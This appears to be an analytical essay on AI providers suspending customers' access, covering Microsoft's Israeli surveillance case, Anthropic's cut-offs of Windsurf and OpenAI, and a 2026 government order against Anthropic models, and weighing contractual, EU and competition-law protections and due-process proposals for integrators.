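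Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not read the customer's data.

Microsoft had announced in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The company had the same business records before and after the newspaper report, so the main difference was that it now knew where to look. Employees who had protested against its Israeli contracts were also putting pressure on it.

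Microsoft left its other work for Israel in place, including cybersecurity. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, and the Guardian's sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but there is little sign that this stopped the unit from continuing it. People who wanted the cut-off may still think it was worth ending Microsoft's involvement.

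The case also shows how this kind of decision differs from the one Anthropic faced in February. Microsoft ran the servers, so it could enforce its rule against a state customer without going to court or getting the customer's agreement.

### Anthropic's limits on Windsurf and OpenAI

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, which makes a tool for programmers. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had received less than five days' notice and had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf had to find other companies that could run Claude for it, and some of its users had to supply their own Anthropic API keys.

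News organisations had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for his company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with long term.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. Cognition bought the company in July instead, and Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access. This suggests that ownership mattered more than computing power, since Windsurf's users would have needed about the same amount of computing power under either owner.

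Weeks later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing Claude's answers with those of its own models. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had also been using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid using Claude to build a competing product.

OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry and helped improve safety. It called the decision disappointing because its own API was still open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Such tests are hard to separate from product development, since a developer can use the same comparison to find a dangerous weakness or to decide which features to copy.

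OpenAI could easily manage without Claude, but Windsurf's business depended on offering programmers the models they preferred. Neither case involved a danger to the public. Anthropic had a legitimate interest in not helping a competitor, but it could have given Windsurf a month to make other arrangements without harming anyone.

### What protects an integrator

Anthropic's standard terms promise integrators 30 days' notice if the company ends a contract without a special reason. But a provider may be able to reduce an integrator's capacity or withdraw a model without ending the contract. Notice periods also don't help when the law requires an immediate cut-off, and a liability cap limits what the integrator can recover afterwards. A large customer can negotiate a fixed amount of capacity, a minimum period of availability for each model and a named contact, but a two-person start-up usually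 can't.

European rules on giving notice and reasons for a cut-off mostly don't fit model APIs. The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation requires online intermediaries to give a business reasons when they suspend it, and 30 days' warning before they terminate its account, with exceptions for legal duties and repeated violations. It was written for marketplaces and app stores, which connect businesses with consumers. A model that answers questions inside a tutoring app doesn't help the app's developer find pupils, so the regulation probably doesn't protect that developer. It could protect a developer that sells through a provider's own app store. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so it would be risky for integrators to rely on it.

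The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to explain why they have suspended someone for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Hosting means storing information at a customer's request, so an API that processes a prompt and returns an answer may not qualify. A customer that keeps files with the provider has a better argument that the provider is hosting. In either case, the requirement doesn't cover a purely commercial decision such as the one on Windsurf, because that wasn't based on anything Windsurf had stored.

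Two other European laws help only indirectly. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for cloud customers to move their data to another supplier. This helps businesses that want to leave more than those that have just lost access. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators technical information about the models, but not to keep supplying access.

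Competition law is a more promising route against a provider that cuts off a rival, but the integrator first has to show that the provider dominates a market. In Europe, it may also have to show that it can't compete without the provider's model. American courts usually let companies choose their customers, with a narrow exception for a monopolist that ends a profitable relationship to harm a competitor. Windsurf would have struggled to show dominance, because it could also buy capable models from OpenAI and Google.

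A platform that most people already use is more exposed to competition law. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority issued an interim order requiring Meta to suspend terms that kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp, so the chatbot companies didn't have to wait years for a final decision. An integrator could hope for relief that quickly only if one model provider became as hard to avoid as WhatsApp is in Italy.

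The table compares how much each protection would have helped in the Fable 5 and Windsurf cases.

| Protection | An integrator using Fable 5 | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days' contractual notice | None, because the order took effect at once | About 25 more days to find capacity, if it covered reductions |
| EU duty to give reasons | None against a US government order | Unlikely to apply |
| Competition law | None | Weak, because several companies sold similar models |
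| Another company's cloud offering Claude | None, because Anthropic withdrew the models there too | Useful, if the cloud had spare capacity |
| A different provider's model | Useful | Useful, though some users wanted Claude |

Using several suppliers is therefore the most dependable protection, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. An integrator that had arranged to use Fable 5 through both Amazon's and Google's clouds would have lost it on both. A second American provider would have kept working in June 2026, since the order named only Anthropic's models. A broader order might cut off that provider too, but an open-weight model on the integrator's own computers would keep working. Customers with foreign staff may also need to know who uses a model and from where, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos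 5* (2026).

Suppose an integrator earns $10,000 a day and has a 5% chance each year of losing access to its model for 19 days. Its expected loss is $9,500 a year. If a backup model can take over after one day, the expected loss falls to $500, so the integrator can justify spending up to $9,000 a year on keeping the backup tested. Counting customers who would never come back would justify spending more. For a product that earns $100 a day, the same calculation gives a limit of $90 a year, and its developer may reasonably go without a backup.

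### Provider discretion and due process

Providers need wide discretion because some customers lie to them and would exploit advance notice of a cut-off or detailed reasons for it. Providers also can't write a rule in advance for every harmful product, and a company that must keep supplying a customer until it has proved a violation may help with something it finds abhorrent. Microsoft could act against the Israeli unit based on business records alone because it didn't need to meet a court's standard of proof.

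Providers can also lose money by cutting off customers for political reasons, which makes it less likely that every such cut-off is self-serving. Anthropic said it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It was describing its own record during a public dispute, and it also benefited from the refusal, because fewer Chinese customers meant fewer opportunities to distil Claude. Still, few companies would give up that much revenue unless they believed in the reason.

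One argument for due process is that an integrator may have staff, customers and years of work tied to one model, and its end users have no say in the provider's decisions. Another is that the provider often competes with the integrator it is investigating and judging. If a provider that sells its own coding assistant suspends another company's assistant on suspicion of misuse, that company can't tell whether any mistake was made in good faith or to weaken a competitor. If the provider gives no reasons, the company can't show that the suspension was wrong either.

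Anthropic made much the same case when the government cut it off. It complained that the letter gave no details and asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own commercial terms let it suspend an integrator it reasonably believes has broken its rules, with only "reasonable efforts" to give notice. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because an integrator can switch to another provider, an option Anthropic doesn't have with the government. But the experience is similar for a small company whose product has just stopped working.

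How much process a customer deserves before a cut-off should depend on the harm that delay could cause. If a model is helping someone attack a hospital's computers, the provider should suspend access immediately and explain why within a day or two. Nothing dangerous would have happened if Windsurf had kept its access to Claude for another month. A provider could promise 30 days' notice of any cut-off that isn't based on safety, fraud, non-payment or a legal order, and still refuse to serve a competitor once the notice period ends.

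Governments could follow a similar rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued days before the June order that the state should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set the standards and the procedure. Such a law could include an emergency power, provided it expired after, say, 14 days unless officials showed their evidence to a judge. Under that limit, Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 by 26 June.

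A provider that promised notice only for commercial cut-offs would have a reason to describe them as safety measures. To discourage this, the provider could be required to name the rule and the kind of evidence in writing when it suspends access, and to show the evidence to an outside arbitrator if the integrator objects. The arbitrator would need to decide within days, because a small integrator could run out of money before an ordinary case ends.
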